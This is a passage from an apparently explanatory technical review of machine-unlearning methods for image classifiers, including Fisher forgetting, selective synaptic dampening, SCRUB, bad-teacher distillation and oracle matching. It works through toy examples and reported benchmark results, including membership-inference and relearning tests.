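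Other recent work changes how developers estimate or reuse the curvature. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* keeps the influence-function update but selects the training examples for the Hessian estimate more carefully. It reports more accurate predictions of what unlearning will do, with less memory and time. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) saves the direction computed for one deletion. When a similar example must be deleted, it rescales the saved direction by a similarity factor instead of solving for a new one. The second update therefore lies along the same line as the first, so it can't be accurate if the two examples pull the weights in different directions.

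### Fisher forgetting: noise without the step

In *Eternal Sunshine*, Golatkar and colleagues began with a Newton step followed by noise. They first tested a more general version, which also corrects for training that stopped before it converged, on logistic regression with one cluster of points to forget. Over 100 random seeds, the distribution of unlearned weights overlapped almost perfectly with that of retrained weights.

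On deep networks, they found that the diagonal Fisher matrix was too crude for the Newton step. They judged it good enough for choosing the noise, so they dropped the step and kept only the noise. The resulting method, Fisher forgetting, is

θ′ = θ + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) · F^(−1/4) · n,

where F is the diagonal Fisher matrix on the retain set and n is standard normal noise. The constant σ_h describes how far the weights are expected to be from the retrained ones, and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets relative to accuracy. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat λσ_h² as a single setting, since σ_h is generally unknown.

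The unusual power of −1/4 comes from balancing two costs. For one weight, noise with variance v raises the expected retain loss by about ½Fv. It also makes the unlearned and retrained weights harder to tell apart, and the remaining KL divergence between their distributions is about ½σ_h²/v. Setting the derivative of

½Fv + ½λσ_h²/v

to zero gives v = √(λσ_h²/F). The standard deviation is the square root of this, which is proportional to F^(−1/4). If one weight has 10,000 times less Fisher information than another, it gets 10 times as much noise. Its variance is 100 times larger, but its contribution to the retain loss is still 100 times smaller.

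The ten-point example shows the drawback of leaving out the Newton step. The noise is centred on θ = 2, while the retrained model has θ = 1. If the noise has standard deviation s, the average KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions is ½(1 + s²), so adding noise only increases it. The guarantee instead compares the noisy unlearned model with a retrained model that has received the same noise, and the divergence between those two distributions of weights is 1/(2s²). With s = 3 this is only 0.06, but the average divergence from the clean retrained model's predictions has risen from 0.5 to 5. As with U-LiRA, the comparison doesn't measure damage common to both models.

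In the formula as written, the forget set also affects the noise only by being left out of the data used to compute F. Removing 100 images out of 50,000 hardly changes the retain set's Fisher values, so two different requests of this size would get almost the same noise. Becker and Liebig report that the published implementation differs slightly from the formula because Golatkar and colleagues made changes that worked better in experiments.

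### What Fisher forgetting achieved

Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network. They trained the network first on CIFAR-100 and then on CIFAR-10, so that the original and retrained weights would stay close. The table gives error rates, averaged over three seeds, for forgetting 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class. "Negative gradient" is their version of gradient ascent.

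| Error on | Original | Retrained | Negative gradient | Fisher forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Test set | 14.4% | 14.6% | 13.4% | 19.8% |

Fisher forgetting's error on the forget set differed from the retrained model's by four points, which is within the variation between retrained models. But it also made the network misclassify 8% of the images it was supposed to keep and raised test error by about five points, so some of the error on the forget set comes from general damage to the network. Fisher forgetting matched retraining less closely on a set of celebrity faces, where forget error was 8.0%, compared with 15.3% for retraining, and retain error rose to 4.8%.

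Negative gradient left the forget error at zero, which suggests that its settings were too weak to change the model. Gradient ascent overshot in the later experiment by Hsu and colleagues, so the 2019 result reflects tuning as much as the method. For a whole CIFAR-10 class, negative gradient matched the retrained model's 100% forget error and 0% retain error, while Fisher forgetting had a retain error of 2.6%.

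Golatkar and colleagues argued for adding noise largely on the basis of relearning time. After negative gradient, random relabelling and the other simple baselines, the network quickly recovered perfect performance on the forget set. After Fisher forgetting, recovery took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needed. This is better evidence of removal than output errors alone, but a network with noisy weights may be slower to relearn any data.

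They also computed an upper limit on how much information about the forget set remained in the weights. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, it was about 33,000 nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Recording the class labels of all 100 images, with ten possible classes, takes only about 230 nats, so the limit rules out very little.

In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, the same group (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) traced the damage to the large distance between the original and retrained weights. Noise large enough to hide that distance also destroys what the network learned from the retain set.

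Part of that distance has no effect on the outputs. Suppose the ten-point model stored θ as the sum of two weights, a + b. Changing a and b without changing their sum would leave the predictions the same, so the Hessian would have no inverse and couldn't be used to determine which pair retraining would reach. Networks with more weights than training examples have many directions like this.

Their new method shifts the weights before adding noise, so less noise is needed. It treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights, which is reasonable when training starts from a pre-trained network and changes it only slightly. Under this approximation, they can calculate where training on the retain set would have ended, including in the directions that don't affect the outputs. The shift is at right angles to the gradients of all the retained examples, so the retained outputs stay the same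 to a first approximation.

The shifted version did better than Fisher forgetting on every measure in the study, but adding more noise still removed more information only by raising test error. The experiments were also tiny, using 500 training images, 25 of them to be forgotten. A naive implementation has to store a square matrix whose sides equal the number of retained images times the number of classes, which means about 5.6 million entries here and some 250 billion for all of CIFAR-10.

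Fisher forgetting did much worse on larger networks. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) applied it to ResNet-18s in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, and accuracy on retained data fell to 1.2% on CIFAR-100 and 12.7% on CIFAR-10, close to random guessing. It also took longer than retraining. Weaker noise would presumably have preserved more accuracy but caused less forgetting.

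### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster and colleagues proposed an alternative that leaves most weights alone. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) looks for weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, and shrinks them:

1. After training, compute the diagonal Fisher values on all the data, F_D, and store them. The developer can then discard the training set.
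2. When a request arrives, compute the Fisher values on the forget set, F_f.
3. Select every weight for which F_f > αF_D.
4. Multiply each selected weight by min(λF_D/F_f, 1).

Suppose a weight of 0.5 has F_f = 50 and F_D = 2, with the usual settings α = 10 and λ = 1. Since 50 is more than 10 × 2, SSD selects the weight and multiplies it by 2/50 = 0.04, which reduces it to 0.02. If F_f were 15, it would be below the threshold of 20, and the weight would stay at 0.5.

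Foster and colleagues chose to shrink weights rather than delete them so that those just above the threshold would lose less than highly specialised ones. But with these settings, every selected weight has a ratio above 10 and keeps less than a tenth of its value. This is close to deletion, though the remainder seems to matter. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, found that accuracy dropped sharply when λ was zero but hardly changed across other values.

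SSD shrinks weights toward zero, which does not necessarily bring them closer to the retrained weights. In the ten-point example, the squared gradient is 81 on the forget point and averages 9 over all the data, a ratio of 9. With α = 10, SSD leaves θ at 2. With α = 5, it moves θ to 2 × 9/81, or about 0.22, past the retrained value of 1. If the forget point were y = −9 instead of 11, the original model would be θ = 0 and the retrained model would still be θ = 1. The Fisher values would be the same, but shrinking would leave θ at 0.

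SSD can still work well when the model should lose an ability altogether, such as recognizing a forgotten class. The table compares SSD with retraining for ResNet-18s. "Attack" is the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classified as training data. CIFAR-20 groups the CIFAR-100 images into 20 broader classes, so forgetting rockets in CIFAR-20 removes only part of a class.

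| Forget set | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, SSD | Attack, retrained | Attack, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Rocket subclass, CIFAR-20 | 10.7% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| Sea subclass, CIFAR-20 | 91.5% | 75.4% | 52.1% | 21.8% |
| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 74.2% | 72.7% |

Forgetting the rocket class changed only 1.7% of the weights, and accuracy on retained data stayed within three points of the retrained model's in all four cases. The sea images show the effect of SSD having no target to match. A retrained model still labels most of them correctly because it learned from similar landscapes in the same broad class, but SSD removed much of that ability. On a vision transformer, an image model built from attention layers, SSD instead removed too little. The attack classified 82% of the sea images as training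 data, compared with 66% for the retrained model.

On the random images, SSD ended up close to the retrained model, but the original model was already close. Averaged over retain accuracy, forget accuracy and the attack, the gap from retraining was 1.2 points for the original model and 1.6 for SSD, so leaving the model unchanged would have been slightly better on these measures.

### Choosing the threshold, and a fault in the code

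SSD's behaviour depends mostly on α. If α is too low, SSD shrinks weights that the retain set needs, and if it is too high, SSD leaves the model unchanged. Schoepf and colleagues found that the usable range for forgetting rockets was about 10 to 80 on CIFAR-100 but only 5 to 25 on CIFAR-20, although the images were identical. Classes in the same data set can also need different values. Forgetting the class "baby" with the setting that worked for other CIFAR-100 classes cut retain accuracy to 44%, compared with 73% for retraining.

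Their adaptive version sets α automatically. It ranks the weights by F_f/F_D and selects those above the percentile

p = 100 − log(1 + 100 · |F|/|D|),

where |F|/|D| is the forget set's share of the data. With natural logarithms, a forget set of 1% leads to shrinking the top 0.7% of weights, and one of 10% to shrinking the top 2.4%. The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar examples share many of the weights that store them. But the number of selected weights depends only on the size of the forget set. Ten typical photographs and ten mislabelled ones would lead to the same number of changes, even though retraining would change the model much more in the second case.

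SSD needs the labels of the forgotten examples to compute the loss. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, removed this requirement by replacing each Fisher value with the average size of

∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂θᵢ,

which measures how strongly weight i affects the squared length of the output vector f(x). The selection and shrinking rules stay the same. This helps a developer who has a list of copyrighted images, for example, but not the labels that the model learned for them.

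The loss-free version did about as well as SSD, and sometimes better. When a vision transformer had to forget the class "lamp", SSD left an accuracy of 37% on it, while the loss-free version reached the retrained model's 0%. It has the same weakness with α, as the results for the rocket class on a ResNet-18 show:

| α | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% |
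| 25 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% |
| Retrained model | 72.8% | 0% |

The choice hardly matters between 5 and 25, but most of the forgetting disappears somewhere between 25 and 50. The retrained model's lower retain accuracy is odd, since removing one class out of 100 shouldn't make the others harder to classify. Differences in training probably explain part of it.

Lanyon and colleagues found a fault in the published code for both versions. The Fisher value should be the average of the squared gradients, but the code averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. In the ten-point example, the correct value over all the data is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9. If all ten points are in one batch, the faulty calculation gives zero, because training ended where the gradients sum to zero. The result also depends on how the data are split into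 batches, so a supposedly deterministic method varies from run to run.

Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code, which made both SSD and its loss-free version deterministic and brought them closer to retraining overall. SSD's results still depended heavily on the original model, however. When it forgot whole classes, the average variance in forget accuracy between original models rose from 0.1 to 455 squared percentage points, a standard deviation of about 21 points, while the variance in retain accuracy fell only from 120 to 93. Lanyon and colleagues had kept the old α, which other researchers had tuned on the faulty values, so retuning it might help. The corrected loss-free version was much steadier on whole classes, with no variation in forget accuracy and a variance of 0.06 in retain accuracy.

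### Adding curvature to gradient steps

Fisher noise and SSD change the weights only once, so no later step can correct their errors. In *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use curvature in repeated steps of ascent and descent. They look for the small change to the weights that would reduce the KL divergence from the retrained model's outputs fastest. Their approximate solution combines ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set and a factor H_fH_r⁻¹, which enlarges changes to weights that matter for the forget set and reduces changes to those that matter for the retain set.

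The update depends on how one measures the size of a change to the model. Ordinary gradient descent uses distance in the weights. Using the change in outputs on the retain set instead gives the update another factor of H_r⁻¹, as in a Newton step. Selective Amnesia, an earlier method for image generators, approximated this curvature only once, with the diagonal Fisher values of the original model, so the estimate becomes outdated as the weights move.

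The new method, called SFR-on, never computes H_r⁻¹. Each round has three steps:

1. From the current weights, take one ascent step on the forget set. Change only the weights whose forget-set Fisher value is high relative to their retain-set value, a selection rule adapted from SSD.
2. Take several descent steps on the retain set.
3. Go back to the weights from the start of the round and move them part of the way towards the result of step 2.

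The descent steps mostly undo the parts of the ascent step that would hurt the retain set. If the retain loss is quadratic and the round starts near its minimum, k descent steps with learning rate η multiply the displacement from the ascent step by (1 − ηh)ᵏ in a direction with curvature h. With η = 0.1 and k = 10, about 0.1% of the displacement survives where h = 5, but 90% survives where h = 0.1. The effect is similar to multiplying by an inverse Hessian, though the factor isn't exactly 1/h. The descent steps also use the curvature at the current weights, so the curvature information doesn't go out of date.

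The ascent term is gentler than in plain gradient difference. Examples that already have a high loss get a smaller weight, and the term fades linearly to zero by the last round. The run therefore can't diverge indefinitely, but its length is fixed in advance, without reference to the retrained model.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues tested the method by forgetting a random 10% of the training images, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and on TinyImageNet with a transformer. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models. The retrained models' own divergence, presumably measured between runs with different seeds, gives a natural lower limit.

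| Model | KL divergence, CIFAR-10 | KL divergence, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Ascent and descent together | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| With the three-step rounds | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| With example weights and Fisher selection as well | 0.15 | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10, each addition brought the outputs closer to those of a retrained model, and the full method came closer than random relabelling and the teacher-student methods in the comparison. On TinyImageNet, the three-step rounds did not change the divergence, so the improvement came from the choice of examples and weights. The full method's divergence there was 0.44, only slightly better than the 0.47 for random relabelling.

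On TinyImageNet, the full method also had a higher forget accuracy than the retrained model. It classified 97.0% of the forgotten images correctly, while the retrained model classified 85.3% correctly. Gradient ascent came much closer to the retrained model, at 83.3%, but its KL divergence was 1.09.

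## Teacher-student methods that start from the original model

Two models can have the same accuracy but produce quite different probabilities, so some unlearning methods train on the probabilities. They use distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015 as a way to compress a large model into a small one. In unlearning, the student is usually a copy of the original model, and training moves its probabilities closer to those of a frozen teacher.

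The teacher's probabilities, known as soft targets, carry more information than a label. For a photo of a truck, they might be 0.90 for truck, 0.08 for automobile and 0.02 for ship, while the label is just "truck". The usual loss is the KL divergence KL(p‖q), where p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's.

The gradient of this loss on the student's logit for class k is qₖ − pₖ. If the student gives the truck a probability of 0.70, the gradient on that logit is −0.20, and a descent step raises it. The gradient shrinks as the two models' predictions get closer and is zero when they match, so training has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent. Whether that end point is good depends on the teacher, and the two best-known methods use the original model, which learned from the forget set.

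### SCRUB: attraction and repulsion

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, proposed SCRUB. The student starts with the original model's weights, and a frozen copy of the original model is the teacher. Let d(x) be the KL divergence from the teacher's output to the student's on example x. SCRUB minimises

α · (average d on the retain set) + γ · (average cross-entropy on the retain set) − (average d on the forget set).

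The α term keeps the student close to the teacher on retained data, and the γ term is the ordinary training loss on the true labels. The last term has a minus sign, so it pushes the student away from the teacher on the forget set.

This repulsion has no effect at the start because the student and teacher are identical. At that point d is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Something else has to separate the models first, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, or training on the retain set.

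Once the models differ, the repulsion is a form of gradient ascent. The teacher's probabilities are fixed, so raising the KL divergence is the same as raising the cross-entropy against its soft labels, and neither has an upper limit. The table compares the two gradients when the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.99.

| Student's probability for the correct class | Gradient on its logit, plain ascent | Gradient on its logit, SCRUB's repulsion |
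|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 0.001 | −0.999 | −0.989 |

The repulsion also has no fixed direction, because d rises whichever way the student moves away from the teacher. In the ten-point example, d is ½(θ − 2)² for every point. If θ is 1.9, the repulsion lowers it further, but if θ is 2.1, the repulsion raises it towards the forget point at 11. A confident classifier can't become much more confident, so the push towards lower confidence is usually much stronger than the push towards higher confidence.

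### What the student inherits from the teacher

The forget set helped to shape the original model's outputs on all the data, including the retained examples. A student that copies those outputs copies some of the forget set's influence with them. In the ten-point example, the teacher predicts 2 and the retained labels are all 1. With α = γ = 1 and no repulsion, the student minimises

½(θ − 2)² + ½(θ − 1)²,

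and settles at θ = 1.5. Its KL divergence from the retrained model is 0.125, down from 0.5, but half of the original distance remains however long the training runs. Giving the labels nine times the teacher's weight brings θ to 1.1.

Adding the repulsion at full strength happens to give the right answer in the toy model. The model makes the same prediction for every point, so repulsion on the forget set cancels attraction on the retain set, and only the labels determine θ = 1. But halving α moves the minimum to 0, as far from the retrained model as the original was, and if α + γ is 1 or less, there is no minimum. Choosing SCRUB's weights therefore poses the same problem as choosing ρ in gradient difference, because the right values depend on the retrained model, which isn't available in practice.

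In a large network, the original and retrained models both fit the retained labels almost perfectly, so copying the teacher on the retained data probably does less harm than in the toy case. The two models differ mostly in the small probabilities they assign to wrong classes, which soft targets, unlike labels, preserve.

### Alternating phases

When Kurmanji and colleagues minimised all three terms together, the loss oscillated. They split the work into phases instead:

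1. Make one pass over the forget set, moving the student away from the teacher.
2. Make one pass over the retain set, minimising the other two terms.
3. Repeat both for a set number of rounds, between two and ten in their experiments.
4. Finish with passes over the retain set alone if its accuracy needs repair, and stop when the forget error has risen without harming the retain error.

The repair lets the teacher's influence return because the repulsion is off during those steps. In the ten-point example, with α = γ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and one step per phase, the alternation settles at about θ = 1.17. Five further steps on the retain set alone bring θ back up to about 1.39, and it would approach 1.5 with more steps.

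The schedule needs careful tuning. On a small version of CIFAR-10, forget passes alone ruined performance on retained data, but with too few of them the forget error fell back. Without the final retain passes, the run never reached a good balance. Kurmanji and colleagues call learning-rate decay "crucial" for controlling the oscillations. They started with a rate of 0.0005 and later cut it tenfold, and they chose batch sizes and numbers of passes separately for each data set and network. The weights α and γ mattered less, and the retain error stayed low across 25 combinations of values between 0.1 and 3.

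### The rewind step

SCRUB aims for a high error on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that this is right for removing biased or wrong labels but wrong for privacy, where an unusually high error gives away which examples the developer deleted. For privacy they add a rewind step, and call the result SCRUB+R:

1. Save the student after every round.
2. Collect held-out examples of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, these are unseen cats.
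3. At the end of the run, measure the final student's error on the held-out examples.
4. Go back to the saved student whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

Suppose the final student misclassifies 40% of the forgotten cats and 12% of the unseen ones. The developer would return to the checkpoint that misclassifies about 12% of the forgotten cats, because a retrained model would not have been trained on either group.

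Rewinding made a large difference when a ResNet-18 had to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class. A simple membership inference attack, for which 50% is guessing, was 65.3% accurate on the original model and 78.0% accurate after SCRUB, so unlearning had made the deleted images easier to identify. Rewinding lowered the attack's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 54.0% for the retrained model. It changed nothing in the comparison's three other settings.

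Rewinding sets only the average error, so it can miss the differences between individual examples that U-LiRA measures. The reference error also comes from the final student, so if the forget passes have damaged that model, its error on unseen cats will be higher than a retrained model's and the target will be too high. Rewinding can't help when the run ends with too low a forget error. Kurmanji and colleagues attribute this failure to tuning that protects retain accuracy and stops the run too early.

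### The bad teacher method

A student can forget without any repulsion if a different teacher supplies the targets for the forget set. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use two. On retained examples the teacher is the original model, which they call competent. On forgotten examples it is an untrained network with random weights, the incompetent or "bad" teacher. With u = 1 for a forgotten example and u = 0 for a retained one, the loss is

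(1 − u) · KL(original‖student) + u · KL(random‖student).

Both loss terms pull the student towards a teacher's output, so neither can keep changing it without limit. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of roughly 0.1. If the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that class's logit is 0.89. When the probability reaches 0.1, the gradient is zero and the cross-entropy on the forgotten example is about 2.3, whereas gradient ascent would keep raising it. The method needs no labels, and in the original experiments it used one pass over the forget set and 30% of the retain set. Chundawat and colleagues report that it ran about 70 times faster than retraining.

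The bad teacher's output is a stable target but usually the wrong one, because a retrained model still recognises most images in a random forget set. Suppose the retrained model gives one of these images 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the nine others, while the original model gives 0.991 and 0.001. The KL divergence from the retrained model's output is about 0.13 to the original model's output and about 1.80 to the bad teacher's, if that is uniform. On this image, a student that matched the bad teacher perfectly would be much farther from the retrained model than the original model is.

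In the ten-point example, the student converges to the average of its targets, which is (9 × 2 + 0)/10 = 1.8 if the untrained teacher has θ = 0. It would match the retrained model's θ = 1 only if the untrained teacher had θ = −8.

Chundawat and colleagues recognised the problem. They give the example of a model that must forget pictures of Boeing aircraft but has seen other aeroplanes. It should still label most Boeings as aeroplanes, rather than guess at random or consistently choose a wrong class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-20 and removed one subclass at a time, and their results show how the method departs from that ideal. "Attack" is the probability that a membership inference attack succeeded on the forgotten images.

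| Forgotten images | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, bad teacher | Attack, retrained | Attack, bad teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 3% | 2% | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Baby | 82% | 77% | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 83% | 84% | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Accuracy came within five points of retraining in all three cases, but the attack results did not. The two measures can differ this way because accuracy depends only on the top answer. A model that gives the right class a probability of 0.10 and each of the 19 others about 0.047 is counted as correct, though its output probabilities are very different from a retrained model's. Chundawat and colleagues treated a lower attack probability as better, which hides this mismatch.

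The random teacher contributes no knowledge of the data, and a substitute that needs less compute works about as well. When a ResNet-34 was trained to forget rockets, its accuracy on them fell to 1% with a random ResNet-34 as the bad teacher and to 5% with a generator of nearly uniform noise. The researchers also tried a bad teacher trained for one pass on half of the retain set. This halved the divergence between the student's outputs and the retrained model's for rockets but doubled it for mushrooms, and it reduced the speedup over retraining to about 20-fold. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains its teacher for longer, and the teacher's accuracy on the forget set approaches the retrained model's during training.

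### Looking inside the network

Both methods train on outputs, which leaves open what happens in the layers before. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, compare the vectors that the unlearned and retrained models compute for the same record just before the final layer. The score for one record is the cosine similarity of its two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Their main measure is

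M₂ = (average similarity on the forget set) − (median similarity on the retain set).

At zero, forgotten records match the retrained model as well as retained records do. Below zero, they match it less well.

They tested small networks on ten tabular datasets, with ten training seeds each. SCRUB and the bad teacher method passed the usual checks on outputs, including a membership inference attack, which did little better than guessing. Both still had negative M₂ values, which were −0.0012 for SCRUB and −0.0037 for the bad teacher with 5% of the data forgotten.

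These gaps are tiny. SCRUB's gap at 5% disappeared when Cosma and Finke replaced the median with the mean, and it turned positive when they trained in small batches instead of on all the data at once. The bad teacher result has another weakness, because their version is quite different from the original method. It has no competent teacher, and on retained records it trains the student towards the random network as well as the true labels. Cosma and Finke interpret a negative M₂ as leftover memory, but training towards random outputs could also produce one by moving forgotten records to places where a retrained model would not put them.

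A second measure, M₄, gives clearer evidence of such displacement by SCRUB. It measures how similar each forgotten record is to its closest retained record inside the unlearned model, then ranks that similarity against the same figure for retained records. A forgotten record whose similarity is typical of retained records scores about 0.50. On three image data sets, SCRUB scored between 0.11 and 0.37 with a ResNet-18, although the original models scored about 0.50. With a three-layer network, it scored between 0.51 and 0.59. The repulsion seems to have isolated the forgotten images in the larger network, though better tuning might prevent this.

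Cosma and Finke also varied the learning rate, adjusting the number of passes to keep total training similar. On a bank-marketing data set, SCRUB's M₂ went from −0.0003 at a rate of 0.0001 to −0.0196 at 0.001. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set was just as sensitive to the learning rate, so repulsion can't be the only cause of this sensitivity.

### Relearning a class without data

Stronger evidence against bad teaching comes from attempts to bring a forgotten class back. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, do this without a single real image. They need the weights of the unlearned model and the identity of the forgotten class:

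1. Draw random vectors of the kind that the final layer takes as input, and let that layer classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors classified with the most confidence and those classified with the least.
3. Leave the labels of the confident vectors alone, and relabel the unconfident ones as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the final layer on these vectors, then test it on real images.

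Unconfident vectors tend to lie near the boundaries between classes. If the earlier layers still group the forgotten images together, a small change to the final layer can be enough for the model to recognise them again. The table gives the average accuracy on the forgotten class after relearning with a ResNet-18. Before relearning, this accuracy was below 4% in every case.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
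|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 33% | 47% | 39% |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 69% | 31% |
| SCRUB | 33% | 75% | 36% |
| Bad teacher | 96% | 97% | 44% |

The retrained model never saw the class, so its 33% on CIFAR-10 must come from features it learned for other classes. Only the excess over that figure suggests that information about the class survived unlearning. By this standard, SCRUB did very well on CIFAR-10 and poorly on CIFAR-100, while bad teaching left the class almost fully recoverable on both.

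In one case, accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class went from 0% after bad teaching to 99.8% after relearning. A plot of the network's internal vectors showed the forgotten images still in a tight cluster. Training had changed the network's answer for those images without breaking up the cluster.

The test may be somewhat biased towards this result, because bad teaching makes the model unconfident about the forgotten class and the procedure searches for regions of low confidence. But an older attack, which builds a prototype of the class from five real images, gave a similar result. It recovered an average accuracy of 71% after bad teaching on CIFAR-10, compared with 11% for the retrained model. On TinyImageNet the figures were 86% and 4%, and SCRUB was also far from retraining there, at 59%. SCRUB's good result with synthetic vectors on that data set therefore does not prove that the class was gone.

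In the same experiments, the bounded target gave steadier results on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Across forgotten classes, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes had a standard deviation of 5.2 points after SCRUB and 0.1 after bad teaching. SCRUB's average was also nine points below the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.7 points for SCRUB and 5.4 for bad teaching. A loss that can't diverge on the forget set can still lower accuracy on retained classes that look similar to the forgotten one.

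### Wrong labels and whole classes

SCRUB does best when the model should stop giving the answer it learned. Kurmanji and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 classes with 100 training images each and swapped the labels of half the images in two of them. These 100 mislabelled images were the forget set. The original ResNet-18 misclassified 56.0% of test images from the two classes, and the retrained model misclassified 24.0%. SCRUB reduced the error to 19.0%, while gradient difference and bad teaching left it above 47%. The five-point gap between SCRUB and retraining is only weak evidence that SCRUB did better, because the experiment used three seeds, with standard deviations of 3.9 points for SCRUB and 1.8 for retraining.

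Repulsion suits this task because the teacher's prediction is wrong. As with plain ascent, the most likely alternative gains the most probability, and for a cat mislabelled as a dog that may well be "cat". Bad teaching instead trains the student to make uncertain predictions for an image that has a correct answer.

In practice, developers rarely find every bad example. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a small white patch on 1% of the training images and labelled them all as one class, so that the model learned to give that label to any image with the patch. They then put only some of the patched images in the forget set. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even retraining failed to correct the model until they had identified at least 80% of the patched images, because the model learned the same error from those left in the retain set. SCRUB, which also trains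 on the retain set, did poorly too.

The exception was a medical data set with only two classes, where SCRUB improved accuracy on patched images even when many of them were still unidentified. With two classes, moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one. The goal here is to outperform a model retrained without the listed images, so not matching that model closely is an advantage. Goel and colleagues also tested swapped labels on CIFAR-10, where SCRUB lowered accuracy on the unaffected classes by an average of 3.3 points.

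Removing a whole class is the other favourable case, since the retrained model never predicts the forgotten label either. Kurmanji and colleagues removed one class of 400 images from CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Forget error | Retain error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 0.1% | 36.9% |
| Gradient difference | 49.5% | 6.9% | 43.2% |
| Bad teacher, ten passes | 85.3% | 7.7% | 43.3% |
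| SCRUB | 100% | 0.8% | 38.3% |
| SCRUB+R | 100% | 0.1% | 37.6% |

SCRUB came close to retraining on all three errors. The comparison may understate how well bad teaching works, because no public code existed at the time and Kurmanji and colleagues wrote their own version. In Chundawat and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, bad teaching left 4.2% accuracy on a removed class, compared with 0% for retraining. They attribute the remaining accuracy to the random teacher, which still gives the removed class about a one-in-ten chance.

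## Teachers built to imitate the retrained model

A student that matches its teacher perfectly is only as close to the retrained model as the teacher is. The retrained model isn't available as a teacher, so several recent methods try to predict or imitate its outputs on the forget set.

### Oracle matching

Georgiev and colleagues first asked how well matching would work with the right targets. They call the retrained model the oracle, and their procedure oracle matching:

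1. Record the oracle's logits on the forget set and on a random sample of the retain set.
2. Starting from the original model, take gradient steps that shrink the squared difference between its logits and the recorded ones.
3. Continue for a few passes over these examples.

In the ten-point example, the oracle outputs 1 for every point, including the forget point at y = 11. With a loss of ½(θ − 1)² on each point, the gradient is θ − 1, which is zero at the retrained model, θ = 1. With η = 0.1, θ after t steps is 1 + 0.9ᵗ, so it falls from 2 to about 1.35 in ten steps and never drops below 1.

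With oracle matching, the developer avoids what Georgiev and colleagues call the "missing targets" problem, which is having to guess how far each example's loss should rise. The targets also account for the way retraining can raise the loss on retained images that resemble the forgotten ones. With SCRUB, the model's outputs on many forgotten images moved toward the retrained model's outputs and then away again, at different times for different images. This rarely happened with oracle matching, so the stopping time mattered much less.

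They tested the method with ResNet-9s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18s on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. Measured by KLoM, the unlearned models' outputs came close to those of retrained models on the forget, retain and validation sets, using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Retraining from scratch and stopping early took more than 60% of the compute of full retraining to do as well on the forget set. A retain sample of about 4% of the data was enough, or 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

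Matching has to include the forget examples. In a simulated linear regression with 400 weights and 100 examples, five of them to be forgotten, less than 0.01% of the change that retraining made to the weights lay in directions spanned by the retained inputs. Matching the retrained model's outputs on the retained examples alone therefore made almost no progress. Combining gradient ascent and descent moved the model quickly towards the retrained one at first, but it then diverged.

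For this kind of regression, Georgiev and colleagues also proved that oracle matching with small random batches converges exponentially fast, while ordinary training on the retain set can't reduce the squared error faster than about 1/t². At the retrained weights, the matching loss is zero on every example, so no batch changes the weights, whereas training on the true labels still moves them in a direction that varies from batch to batch.

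### Datamodel matching

The practical version, datamodel matching, replaces the oracle's outputs with predictions. It uses data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects each of a model's outputs:

1. Before any deletion request arrives, train many models on random halves of the training data.
2. For each input x and each class, fit a linear regression that predicts the output on x from the list of examples each model trained on. The coefficient βᵢ(x) estimates the effect of including example i.
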